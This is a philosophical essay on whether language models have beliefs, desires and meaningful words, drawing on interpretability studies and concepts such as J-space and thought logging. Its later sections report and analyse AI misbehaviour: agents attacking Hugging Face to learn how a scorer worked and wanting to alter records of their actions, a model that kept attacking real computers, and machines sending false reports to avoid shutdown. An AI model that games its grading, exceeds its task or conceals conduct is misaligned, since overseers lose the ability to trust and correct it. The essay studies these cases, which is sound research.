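Someone who had only drawn triangles on flat paper might think that the angles of a triangle must add up to 180 degrees. But on a globe, a line from the North Pole to the equator, another a quarter of the way round the equator, and a third back to the pole enclose a figure with three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees. It is more natural to say that flat triangles are one kind of triangle, and that some of what she believed applied only to that kind, than to say that only flat figures are triangles. The narrower definition would miss what the two figures have in common. The globe example gives her no reason to deny that there are triangles, or to doubt what she knew about flat ones.

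If alien contents are possible, human meaning could be one kind among several, as a flat triangle is one kind of triangle. Human words would still refer and human sentences would still be true or false, so this is not eliminativism. Other minds would have contents too, so parochialism about content in general would be wrong, but parochialism about more specific semantic categories, such as reference and truth, could be right. If someone used Rayo's lists to think about the world, the lists would have truth conditions, but their parts would not refer to anything. A mind that worked entirely with probabilities might have neither reference nor truth, though its states could still be more or less accurate. On this picture, reference applies to the fewest kinds of mind, truth to more, and content to the most.

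A parochialist may object that the widest category isn't really content, and that philosophers who call it that have introduced a successor concept. Eklund himself sometimes writes "truth*" for whatever might play the role of truth in an alien language. The word matters less than whether the things it covers are really similar. The forecast is clearly similar to a true statement, since people use both to decide whether to take an umbrella. The case for similarity is weaker for a machine whose states nobody can connect with anything it does well or badly. The parochialist can reasonably say that such a machine has no better claim to content than the pet rock until someone finds a connection. But she can't show that a machine's states are meaningless just by showing that they don't refer to anything, or that they are neither true nor false.

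## What language models show about the three views

Researchers have looked harder for such a connection in language models than in any other machine. They can ask a model the same question a thousand times, record every number inside it while it answers, change some of those numbers and run it again, which nobody can do with a person. But a global eliminativist, a parochialist and a universalist could accept the same measurements and still disagree about whether the model believes anything, so it helps to ask beforehand what each expects.

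### Whether a model's conduct is stable enough

A universalist expects that as models become more capable, people will be able to predict more of their behavior from beliefs and desires. Where the predictions fail, she expects the model to lack some ability. A parochialist expects failures that have no counterpart in people, and expects them to continue as the models improve. A global eliminativist would not be surprised if talk of belief succeeded or failed at predicting what machines do, because she already thinks it is false of people even though it often predicts what they do.

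Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. A small change in the wording of a request can make a model behave very differently. A job applicant will be polite whether a friend advises her to be "courteous" or "nice", because she wants the job either way. If a model's behavior depended on which word the user chose, it would be hard to say what the model wanted.

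They suggest two replies. The first is that each conversation creates a separate agent. If a model writes poetry on Monday and plays chess on Tuesday, Tuesday's agent wants to win at chess and has no interest in poetry. Each believer is then very short-lived, and an observer can't rely on what she learned about one agent's wants when she meets the next. The second reply is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, produces all the different behavior. The model then gives inconsistent answers because it doesn't always say what it believes. An observer could test this by predicting which answer would please each user. She would need to make the prediction before seeing the model's answer, because afterwards she could explain any answer as an attempt to please.

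Some of the mistakes that language models make reveal less about how they think than they seem to. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) discusses an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon who is about to operate on his son says "That boy is my son". The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have given this answer, apparently by thoughtless repetition, even when someone had rewritten the riddle so that the mother died. People make similar mistakes. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know the story is about Noah. Models have also had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry". A program divides text into chunks called *tokens*, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", before a model processes it, so the model has no direct access to the letters. This is more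 like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. Parochialists predict neither kind of failure, since the first has a human counterpart and the second comes from a missing ability.

Economic games provide some evidence of planning. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Mei and colleagues (2024) found that an early version of ChatGPT tended to offer more if it had already played as the responder. A later version, based on GPT-4, did not, but it asked for less as the responder if it had already played as the proposer. Perhaps playing one role taught the models something about the other. But a model's earlier words always influence its later ones, so these changes are weak evidence of strategy.

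Coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs, give stronger evidence. They divide a large task into parts, write code, test it and try something else when the test fails. Some write out a plan and then follow it. It is natural to say that such an agent believes there is a fault in a certain file and intends to fix it. Goldstein and Levinstein mention three complications:

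- The user chooses the agent's goal.
- The agent begins each session with no memory of the last.
- Training, the developer's instructions and the user's instructions all influence what the agent does, and nothing clearly ranks them.

The first seems minor, since an employee can want to finish a job that her manager gave her. The second isn't decisive either, because people with severe amnesia still have many beliefs. Unlike Mrs T, a coding agent that has forgotten yesterday still has much related information to draw on. The third is more serious, because an observer who can't tell which influence will determine the agent's behavior can't say what the agent wants, even if she can describe each influence separately.

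Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the evidence about behavior is inconclusive. It gives some support to the universalist, because coding agents can carry out longer plans than the models in the games, and their behavior is easier to describe in terms of beliefs and goals. A parochialist who thinks such descriptions are useful but false can accept all of this. The evidence counts only against a parochialist who expected the descriptions to become less useful as machines improved.

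### Agents that keep their beliefs in a file

Some programs combine a language model with a file of English sentences about what has happened and what to do next. *AI Wellbeing* calls these *language agents*. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Joon Sung Park and colleagues put 25 of them in a simulated town. A program recorded what each agent observed, picked out the records that seemed relevant, and passed them to a language model, which wrote plans in English. The researchers gave one agent the goal of throwing a Valentine's Day party. Twelve others received invitations, and five of them came.

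These agents resemble the greenhouse program, with a language model in place of its few fixed rules. Ramsey and colleagues' argument doesn't apply to the sentences in the file, just as it doesn't apply to that program. But an operator still has to check that the sentences affect what the agent does. If she deletes the sentence about the invitation and the agent goes to the party anyway, that sentence wasn't playing the role of a belief about the party.

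A universalist can treat the sentences that pass this test as beliefs, or at least as parts of beliefs. An eliminativist about humans can agree that these sentences play the role that folk psychology describes. A parochialist would probably say that they mean something only to the people who read them, not to the model.

### Whether a model's words mean anything

A global eliminativist about content expects that whatever deprives a model's words of meaning also deprives human words of it. A parochialist expects to find that models lack something that settles what people mean. A universalist expects the same conditions for meaning to apply to people and models, and can accept that models don't meet them.

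Language models may lack contact with the world, since many of them have learned from text alone. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing changes the model, so a causal chain connects cats to the model. They add that a state can represent something without being caused by it. A barometer reading can represent a coming storm although the storm doesn't cause the reading, because a fall in air pressure causes both. They also note that this concern doesn't apply to models that take in images as well as text.

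Their most interesting reply is that a model could form hypotheses about whatever produced the text, as scientists do about things too small to see. Shai and colleagues (2024) trained models only on the symbols generated by a process with hidden states. The models' internal activity came to represent how probable each hidden state was, given the symbols so far. This shows that a network can recover hidden structure from symbols. But many different things could share that structure, so the experiment doesn't show that a model's states are about cats in particular.

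Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give a different argument:

1. An output has a literal meaning only if whatever produced it had certain intentions.
2. Language models can't have such intentions.
3. So their outputs have no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with a story about Sita, who says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she thinks she sees the animal. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would judge that what she said is false, which suggests that her word meant the animal because she intended it to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to words that aren't ambiguous, because any string of sounds could belong to countless possible languages, and something has to settle which one the speaker is using. On their view, Sita doesn't have to think about languages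 or conventions, and it is enough if a thought containing her concept of the animal explains why she said "bat".

They support the second premise by arguing that nothing inside a model could settle what "bat" means, because the model encodes the word with the same numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true only of the first step. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer of the model then changes the numbers for a word in light of the words before it, so the numbers for "bat" can come to differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. If that difference also affects what the model writes, the model has something quite like the connection between concept and speech that Hattiangadi and Schoubye look for in Sita.

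They also imagine a community whose language, English*, has the same grammar as English but different meanings. They argue that a model trained on the community's writing would end up with the same internal connections if the text had the same statistical properties. But what people write depends partly on what is happening around them. If "rain" meant cheese, people would use it on different occasions and next to different words. The text would stay the same only if the facts changed to match, or if the meanings were swapped so that every sentence stayed true in the same circumstances, as in the example of Boris Johnson and the toothbrush. The second case threatens the meaning of human words too. The first leaves a real difference between people and models, since Sita can see whether it is raining, but a model with a camera might be able to as well.

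Another objection is that speakers can borrow meanings. Suppose Lucy first hears of the mathematician Peano from an unreliable website, which says that he proved a certain theorem. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, although she knows nothing true about him. Perhaps models borrow meanings from their training text in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that Lucy has to intend to use the name as the website did. If she decides to call her pet aardvark "Peano", her word refers to the aardvark.

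They accept that people learn a great deal from models. In their view, readers pretend that a competent speaker produced the text and choose the interpretation likely to teach them most. Someone might do the same with a trail in the sand that looks like an English sentence, even if she knows an ant made it by accident. The comparison seems weak, because the ant would have left the same trail if the facts, or its surroundings, had been different, whereas a model's answer depends on the question and on a vast amount of text about the subject.

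Even if the argument succeeds, a universalist can accept it, because its first premise applies to people too, and a machine with the right intentions would meet the condition it sets.

### Separate beliefs inside a network

Studies of the inner workings of models test the views more directly. An eliminativist who relies on Ramsey and colleagues expects a network's information to be so tangled together that nobody could change one item without affecting the rest. A universalist expects a capable network to have states that carry information about particular matters and guide what it does, however it stores them. A parochialist can allow for such states, but expects them to lack some of the features that make human states beliefs.

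Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. They then trained a separate program, called a *probe*, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. But the model might have merely recorded the moves, and the probe might have learned the rules and used them to work out the board. To test this, the researchers altered the activity that the probe used for a particular square. The model's predictions changed to match the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced that board.

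Ramsey and colleagues had said that a pattern of activity can't be a belief partly because a network has only one at a time. Here a single pattern carries information about 64 squares, and researchers can change what it says about one of them. The information doesn't need a unit of its own, either. Networks can store many features as overlapping patterns across the same units, so that each unit contributes to many features while the features remain distinct. This is close to the hidden storage that Ramsey and colleagues couldn't rule out. (Other researchers think the Othello model chooses its moves by thousands of narrow rules. If so, its reasoning is untidy, but it still represents the board.)

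A model's activity soon fades, so any lasting information has to be in its weights. Meng and colleagues (2022) changed selected weights so that a model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then completed other sentences about the tower as if it were there. But a stored fact can be oddly isolated from closely related ones. Berglund and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent. People also find some facts easier to recall in one direction, but someone who has learned who Anna's mother is doesn't usually need to learn separately who that woman's daughter is.

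In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues came close to answering a question like the one about which belief Inspector Clouseau used. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features connected with Texas and answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced these features with ones connected with California, it answered "Sacramento". They also found signs of a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the inference through Texas may have been only part of the explanation. Their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

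These studies undermine the step from "this is a neural network" to "it has no separate beliefs". They don't show that human brains store beliefs separately, so an eliminativist about people could still be right. They also weaken any parochialist argument that machines can't have beliefs because of the way networks store information.

A belief is more than stored information, however. A model has information about where both Sherlock Holmes and the British prime minister live, but to have beliefs it should treat only the prime minister's address as a fact about London. Two research groups reported in 2023 that a probe could detect from a model's activity whether it was processing a true or a false statement. Levinstein and Herrmann tested these probes and found that they did badly when statements were changed in simple ways, such as by adding "not". The probes may be detecting something that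 often accompanies truth, such as how commonly a statement is repeated. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models mark claims as true, and the evidence that models have beliefs is weakest on this point.

### What a model can put into words

People can't report everything that happens in their minds. Someone can say what she sees, but not how her brain works out the distance to it. A universalist might expect a model to have the same mix of states it can report and states it can't. A parochialist who ties belief to language, as Frankish does for one of his two kinds of belief, would want to know whether a model has any states it can report.

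*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes how Gurnee and colleagues addressed this in July 2026. They developed a method called the Jacobian Lens, which finds patterns of activity that make particular words more likely to appear later in what the model writes. They call the set of these patterns *J-space*, which makes up a specific part of the model's activity. They describe it as a form of *global workspace*, the term some psychologists use for the part of the mind whose contents are available to many processes, including speech.

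The universalist can point to J-space as a similarity between models and people that doesn't depend on what either is made of. But a pattern that makes "Paris" more likely isn't yet a belief about Paris, because a belief needs content that could be true. The activity outside J-space isn't necessarily alien, because human vision also has parts that nobody can report, and neuroscientists can describe them.

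Researchers have also studied the belief that one is being tested, which was this report's first example. According to Pierucci and colleagues, the studies measured different things, and their results don't fully agree. One found that leading models could tell records of tests from records of ordinary use better than chance, though less well than people. Others found that researchers can sometimes detect this distinction in a model's activity when the model says little about it. They also found that detecting a test, acting differently because of it, and having an internal state that researchers can adjust may be partly independent of one another.

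A case from 2026 shows how this makes it harder to describe what a model believes. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, investigated tests in which it had told models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up let them reach real computers. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that everything was simulated, despite strong evidence that it had reached the real internet. When researchers made this clearer, it still didn't reliably stop its attacks. Anthropic revised its account and warned against inferring what Claude "believed" from its written reasoning alone. It also found weak evidence that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state.

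All three views can accommodate this. A universalist can compare the model to a person who deceives herself, or who has an in-between belief of the kind Schwitzgebel describes. A parochialist can say that ordinary words work for people because what they say, do and privately think usually agree, and that the words stop working when these disagree too often. An eliminativist never expected a single state to explain speech, action and private thought.

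### Counting the concepts that people lack

If models have states with unfamiliar contents, researchers may be able to find those states without knowing what they mean. Pierucci and colleagues propose searching for *xeno-representations*, distinctions that a model represents and uses but for which people have no adequate concept. Such a state would occur reliably, and changing it would change what the model does, but no description of what it represents would fit well. In one imaginary example, a state responds to a misleading promise, a musical phrase that doesn't end as expected, and a late exception that changes the meaning of a law. "Broken expectation" comes close to describing it, but the model's category might be more exact. Pierucci and colleagues report no experiment that has found a xeno-representation.

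All three views allow for such states. An eliminativist who accepts Churchland's idea that a sentence captures only part of a more complicated brain state would expect to find something similar in people. A parochialist about particular semantic categories would see such states as support for that view, and a universalist about belief can accept that some beliefs have unfamiliar contents.

Pierucci and colleagues argue that there is plenty of room for them. In outline:

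1. A description is a finite string of symbols from an alphabet that is finite or countable. We could therefore put all possible descriptions in a numbered list.
2. Suppose a model has infinitely many possible internal states. A property is any set of those states.
3. By a theorem of the mathematician Georg Cantor, no numbered list could include all the properties.
4. So some properties have no description.

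The mathematics is correct, but it also applies to a pendulum. If the pendulum can be at infinitely many angles, there are more sets of angles than descriptions, but those sets have no function in the pendulum. The argument also applies to a human brain if we treat its voltages as continuous, so it doesn't show a difference between people and machines.

Actual models have a finite number of states, because computers store numbers with limited precision. With N states there are 2^N properties, and we could describe each one by listing the states that have it. Even twenty units that are each on or off have 1,048,576 possible states, and the number of properties has more than 300,000 digits. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that in the finite case the gap is only between short descriptions and very long ones. They also say that their argument is about possible properties, and that experiments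 are needed to find out which of these a model uses.

If a model uses a distinction, some part of the model has to respond differently to states on either side of it. The weights and instructions for that part are a finite list, and that list is itself a description of the distinction. So an actual model could never use a property that had no description at all, but it might use one whose description is far too long for anyone to understand.

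Having a description is also different from having a concept. Everyone can understand the description "the first and fifteenth words both contain the letter a," but hardly anyone would ever think of the property it describes. Pierucci and colleagues rightly point out that researchers have to label examples with a category people already have before they can train a probe, so it isn't surprising that most of what they find is familiar. This weakens the evidence that models contain only human concepts, but it isn't evidence that they contain others.

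It also matters whether "people have no concept of it" means that nobody has one yet or that nobody could acquire one. The chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. Lisa Schut and colleagues, in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), searched its internal activity for concepts that didn't appear in human play and kept only those they could teach to another version of the network. They then gave four grandmasters chess positions that illustrated these concepts. The players tried to find the best moves, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

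Four players are very few, and practice may explain some of the improvement. The researchers had also chosen concepts that could be taught, at least to a machine, and chess players already share a board, a set of rules and a goal with AlphaZero. So the result shows how a concept could be new to people and still learnable, but not that people could learn every concept a machine might use. The grandmasters may have learned to use the concepts without being able to define them, much as people learn to recognise a face. They learned from examples, without a translation, which is closer to what Cappelen and Dever call integration than to what they call bridging.

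### Explaining a model without explaining away its mind

Many people think these studies are irrelevant because a language model is "just predicting the next word" or "just multiplying matrices". Grzankowski and colleagues distinguish two arguments of this kind. The first is that we don't need beliefs to explain what a model does, because its mechanism or training already explains it. The second is that the model's mechanism or history rules beliefs out.

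The first argument works only if a mechanical explanation of behavior rules out one in terms of beliefs and desires. In people it doesn't seem to. Neurons made the applicant's mouth move, but she also smiled because she wanted the job. If an explanation in terms of neurons doesn't rule out her desire, it is unclear why one in terms of matrices should rule out a model's. A global eliminativist can apply the same argument to people and conclude that nobody has beliefs. A parochialist accepts that people have beliefs, so she has to say why a mechanical explanation rules them out in machines but not in people.

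Hattiangadi and Schoubye may be comparing language models with people unfairly. They contrast a model that turns a question about the New York subway into numbers with Sita, who understands the question, remembers which train to take and wants to help. They describe the model's mechanism but Sita's thoughts, and a description of Sita's neurons wouldn't mention trains either.

Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a network that had learned to add numbers the way people add hours on a clock, where three hours after eleven is two. At first it only memorised the examples, so it got all of them right but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 rounds of training, it had learned a general method, which represented numbers as positions on a circle and added them by moving round it. The researchers explained this mechanism in detail, but nobody would conclude that the network wasn't really adding,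 because the explanation showed how it added. Whether such an explanation gives reason for doubt depends on the mechanism. If the researchers had found a table of memorised answers instead, they would have had good reason to doubt that the network had learned to add.

Even when the explanations do compete, the mechanical one isn't always better. "It predicts the next word" fits anything a model might write, so it doesn't help anyone guess what the model will write. Suppose a model correctly says that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, because she doesn't know that Anne has moved it. If the explanation is that the model can keep track of false beliefs, the model should also succeed with other stories about them, and further tests could show that it doesn't.

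The argument is more convincing about conscious experience than about belief. A model trained on millions of human descriptions of pain would produce similar descriptions whether or not it felt anything, so its reports are poor evidence that it does. But if a belief is mainly a state that carries information and guides conduct, then a model that learns such states in order to predict text has acquired something of the same kind as a belief.

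The second argument depends on a requirement that machines can't meet. Bender and colleagues (2021) said that a model's text has no communicative intent behind it, because the model never shared thoughts with a listener during training. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that later training rewards models for answers that people prefer, and that a model might learn to represent what its readers think and want in order to give such answers. They also doubt that anyone knows enough about minds to say which histories are necessary. That doubt is a fair objection to Bender and colleagues, but it also applies to the universalist, who can't be sure that no particular history is necessary.

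Grzankowski and colleagues think it is reasonable to ascribe belief to a model in a limited sense, which they suggest calling *F-belief*, after Fodor. An F-belief is an internal state that has a content and plays the usual role of a belief. It might lack much that human beliefs have, such as emotional texture, but it would still be genuinely mental. A parochialist can reply that F-belief is a successor concept, as she might also say of Schwitzgebel's "belief*". That reply is hard to refute by studying models because it is about what people already mean by "belief".

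How people talk about language models is better evidence about the ordinary concept of belief. Grzankowski and colleagues treat the widespread habit of ascribing beliefs to models as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, about that concept. Scientists corrected ordinary usage when they found that kelp isn't a plant, but they still looked for a category that fitted most of what people called plants. If people go on describing models as believing things, even after learning how the models work, it will become harder to maintain that the ordinary concept applies only to humans. Much depends on whether they mean it literally, since people also say that a car doesn't want to start, but take it back when asked if they are serious.

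## How to describe, predict and judge advanced artificial agents

When someone says that a car doesn't want to start, it hardly matters whether they mean it literally. The words investigators use to explain why an AI system did something harmful matter more, because other people will act on the explanation.

In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research investigated the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that it seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that graded the agents' work, rather than by stealing answers.

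### What "motivated" commits the investigators to

The finding must be about the motives of the agents that took part, since an attack has none of its own. METR looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Other AI agents read the reasoning these 100 had written and tagged each one with every apparent reason for joining. They tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. They also picked each agent's main motive, which was the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for roughly 30. METR had no time to check the tags carefully, and thinks the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

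METR's use of the word "motivated" implies that something in each agent represented a result, such as finding out how the scorer worked, and led the agent to do things that might bring it about. This goes beyond the fact that the agents wrote about the scorer, but it doesn't imply that they felt anything.

METR's word "primarily" also implies that one interest did more than the other to make the agents join, since most of them apparently had both. People assume the same about Alice's two reasons for going to the office. If an agent's states were as intermixed as those of Ramsey and colleagues' small networks, there might be no fact about which interest made it join.

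Researchers could test this by giving some copies of the agents a full description of the scorer, giving others the solutions, and seeing which copies still joined. METR couldn't run this test because OpenAI had shut down the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. Activity against Hugging Face fell when the agents found nothing useful about the scorer, but many of their runs had also ended by then.

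That leaves the agents' written reasoning as the main evidence. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, warns that such reasoning is often unfaithful to the process that produces a model's answers and is probably incomplete. The word "seemed" is therefore an important qualification in METR's finding.

It also matters whether motives are attributed to a model or to the agents built from it. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) distinguishes a bare language model, which does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system, from that larger system. It argues that the concept of belief is tied to behaviour, so speaking of the beliefs of something completely passive is misleading. If the same is true of motives, METR's finding is about hundreds of agents rather than the one model that most of them shared.

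### Three versions of the finding

A universalist can accept METR's finding as it stands. She would say that most of the agents wanted to know how the scorer worked and joined the attack because they hoped to learn this from it.

A parochialist would say that most of the agents were in states that led them to do whatever, according to their information, might reveal how the scorer worked, but that these states were not desires. A global eliminativist about belief and desire can describe the agents this way too, but she has to describe the investigators in the same way, since on her view they didn't want to find anything out either.

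These versions support the same predictions:

- An agent that already had a full description of the scorer would be less likely to join than one that already had a solution to its task.
- An agent would lose interest in Hugging Face if it learned that there was nothing about the scorer there.
- If Hugging Face had been out of reach, the agents would have looked for the information somewhere else.

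None of these predictions mentions desire. If they were false, that would count against the universalist's version of the finding as much as against the others.

An eliminativist about content has more difficulty, because even the parochialist's version mentions information and what it is about. She could say that certain strings of text made certain actions more likely. But the agents' many different actions had little in common physically. They were alike in that each might have helped an agent to pass if that agent's information about the scorer had been correct. If she can't say this, she has only a list of past actions, which gives her little help in predicting what an agent will try next.

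Some predictions do depend on treating the agents like people. If a student broke into an office to find out how her exam would be marked, we would expect her to hide this from everyone, and if she said it was wrong, we might expect her to hesitate. The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes that it was unethical, but this rarely stopped them. They wrote a great deal about getting past automated checks and very little about hiding their conduct from people. Many wanted to alter the record of their actions, but they showed no interest in altering the record of their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full record could have read that too.

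This partly supports the parochialist, because the word "motive" creates expectations that were wrong here. The universalist can reply that even in people, a motive never guaranteed guilt or secrecy.

### A mistake that explains what the agents did

The best reason to attribute beliefs to the agents is that they were wrong about how they would be scored. Within hours, some of them had worked out how to produce the answers their tasks required. As METR understands it, an agent could then have passed by submitting its answer. But the agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, and hundreds of them worked for days on ways to get around this check, which OpenAI had never set up.

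An observer who knew the real rules and that the agents were trying to pass would have predicted that they would hand in the answers and stop. She would have needed to know what the agents took the rules to be to predict what they did. An engineer who examined only the real scorer would have found nothing to explain their behaviour.

A parochialist or an eliminativist can accept this explanation if her replacement for the concept of belief covers states that can be wrong. A concept that covered only what the agents detected, or only what they knew, would leave out the mistaken state that matters most here.

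### Chalmers's generalised attitudes

Chalmers proposes describing machines in terms of *generalised propositional attitudes*, which include attitudes such as belief and desire, but also states that people might not want to call by those names.

He keeps the distinction between an attitude and its content. If we find that a system is using the concepts of killing and of humans, we still need to know whether it is representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". If we find that it represents an earthquake, we still need to know whether it treats the earthquake as something that has happened or as something to bring about. He also keeps the principle that a system tends to do what would achieve its goals if its picture of the world were correct. Because this allows the picture to be incorrect, his concept can explain what the agents did about the imaginary check.

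He drops the requirement that the system have a mind. On his account, even a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal that it be 70. Nor does he require contents to be structured like sentences, so a mouse's map-like representation of its surroundings counts. He expects researchers to replace "belief" and "desire" with more precise categories as they learn more.

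Chalmers isn't using the concept to decide what has a mind, so it can include thermostats, even if that may seem to make it too easy to satisfy, as Block complained of liberal theories of mind. It is unsurprising that METR's agents had goals in this sense, but it would be useful to learn which ones.

Chalmers proposes *thought logging*, in which a program would take a full description of an AI system's workings, perhaps with some facts about its surroundings, and list the system's attitudes over time. In his example, a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with a probability of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, adopts the goal of making that move, and makes it. Researchers could check such a log by changing one of the states it lists and seeing whether the system then behaves as the altered log predicts. If the system had alien contents, researchers might need new notation to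 record them, even imperfectly, which would be a form of bridging.

Nobody has built a general thought logger, and Chalmers expects the project to take decades. Present methods are better at finding concepts than at telling goals from beliefs. Researchers found a feature in one of Anthropic's models that was active when the model was sycophantic. Chalmers points out that someone can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy, so the feature might correspond to a character trait rather than a goal or even a concept. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) similarly criticizes research groups for building tools to detect beliefs without a shared understanding of what they were looking for.

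### Instrumental knowledge and belief*

Chalmers refers to a 2024 paper by Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul on what language models know. They credit language models with *instrumental knowledge*, which they define in terms of abilities. They contrast it with the worldly knowledge people ordinarily have, which draws on a structured model of how things are. They think a language model might have some worldly knowledge too, depending on how far its abilities involve such a model.

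The difference resembles that between a driver who follows directions to the station and one who knows the town. Both can get there on a normal journey, so an observer would have to close a road to tell them apart. Similarly, researchers can learn whether a machine has more than instrumental knowledge by changing a task so that a routine no longer works.

This concept covers success at tasks without assuming that success comes from understanding the world. It suits a machine whose abilities people can test but whose workings they don't understand. It doesn't help with the agents' mistake about the scorer, because a mistake isn't knowledge of any kind. It also doesn't cover what a system will use its abilities for.

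Schwitzgebel's concept of belief*, which is belief without the conscious experiences, does apply to the mistake. An observer can tell whether a system believes* something by seeing whether it acts and draws conclusions as a believer would in different situations. METR's agents planned around the imaginary check, drew conclusions from it, and warned newcomers about what might make them fail it. This is good evidence that they believed* the scorer would make the check.

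Schwitzgebel expects that people "might forgivably forget to pronounce the asterisk". This would do little harm if they only wanted to predict what a system will do. It could do more harm if they also assumed that the system had the experiences, because the asterisk's only purpose was to prevent that assumption.

For a parochialist, all three are successor concepts, which serve some of the same purposes as "belief" or "knowledge" where the old word doesn't apply. Chalmers himself thinks several notions are close to what "belief" means, and that disputes about which one is *really* belief are at least partly verbal.

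### Stating goals in human concepts

People who build an agent usually want to choose its goals. This could be difficult even if universalism is true and machines have desires just as people do, because human concepts might not fit the choices a machine faces.

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines an AI system that exceeds humans in cognitive ability roughly as much as humans exceed ants. It would probably have options that no human could have dreamed of. Nobody can give an example of such an option, so he asks what would have happened if ants had somehow been able to make humans do what the ants wanted, as understood through the ants' own concepts.

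He answers with seven short memoirs by humans who serve the ants. In the first, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. When a disease kills the colonies, the humans don't know what to do, because they have never studied anything beyond these tasks. In the second, they have more freedom and crave the satisfaction of killing anteaters, so they cover much of the land with anteater farms and release the animals beside the colonies. The ants couldn't have foreseen this, and no one could explain it to them afterwards.

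Stricter rules create other problems. If humans are only allowed to give the ants information, they can't explain infectious disease to them. If humans are only allowed to do things that ants would recognise, they can lead infected ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some of them would like to travel at close to the speed of light, so they could see other colonies develop more quickly. Conitzer isn't sure there is any fact about what the ants would want, because ants that could understand such things would have to be very different from real ones.

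The ants have two kinds of difficulty, one of which concerns the means to a goal. An ant may have no concept of an antifungal, but if it can distinguish a living colony from a dead one, the goal "keep the colony alive" covers using an antifungal. People likewise ask doctors to cure them without knowing how the cure will work. Such a goal is risky because it also covers means that nobody would have accepted.

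The other difficulties concern the results themselves. In the sixth memoir, humans spread through the galaxy to protect the ants but leave them on Earth, because the Ant Hill is sacred and no one may alter it. The ants' concept of an ant hill may not determine whether an altered hill on another planet would still be one, just as "noon" is indeterminate at the South Pole. Human concepts have similar gaps. If a machine could replace a person's brain with electronic parts, one cell at a time, an instruction to keep her alive might not determine whether it should do so.

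We can use human concepts to state some goals even for a machine with options we can't imagine. These concepts work best when they clearly apply to the result however the machine brought it about, as "everyone is dead" would. They work less well when the machine has to choose between futures that differ from the present in ways the concepts have never had to cover.

Eliminativism would also cause a problem for a machine told to satisfy people's desires. Conitzer gives the example of people who care about what happens to ghosts, which leaves an AI system that realises there are no ghosts in a difficult position. If there are no desires, the machine would be in the same position. An eliminativist would have to restate its goal in terms of whatever people have instead, but a parochialist wouldn't, because she thinks that people do have desires.

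Conitzer's argument is about systems vastly more intelligent than people, and he accepts that current methods may be useful for weaker ones. He also considers whether people could, with enough effort and help, learn to understand whatever a machine understands. He isn't confident that they could, and notes that physicists still have no good intuitive understanding of quantum physics after a century. The four grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero's chess concepts are a small piece of evidence that people can learn at least some of what a machine understands.

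### Looking for deception

In the ordinary sense, to deceive someone is to give them a false belief on purpose. A parochialist who thinks that machines have no purposes must therefore say that machines never deceive anyone, even when they send their operators false reports to avoid being switched off. But the operators still need to detect such reports, so they need a test that doesn't depend on the ordinary concept of deception.

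In a separate progress report, METR (2026) rates incidents on two scales: how far an agent "knowingly" went beyond what its user intended, and what steps it took to avoid detection or conceal evidence. A parochialist could replace "knowingly" with a different condition, for example that the agent's instructions or reasoning mentioned the limit and that this affected what it did. The second scale is closer to describing behaviour, though it still requires judging what the steps were for.

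Tests like these could miss conduct that fits no human category. Someone who searches an agent's records for lies must already have the concept of a lie, and any search that began with a list of familiar concepts would miss the xeno-representations that Pierucci and colleagues propose to look for. Searches also reflect what the searchers find interesting. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes a search for misaligned behaviour and advises caution about how often each kind occurred, because the search was deliberately aimed at interesting failures.

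METR's investigation suggests some ways around this problem. The investigators ranked the agents' messages by how strongly other agents reacted to them, which can pick out an important message before anyone has classified it. They also introduced a category, "self-risking experiments", for cases in which an agent risked failing its own task to get information for the others. A search for lies wouldn't have found these cases, but the investigators could describe them in ordinary English once they had noticed them, so conduct that doesn't fit a test's categories can still fit human concepts.

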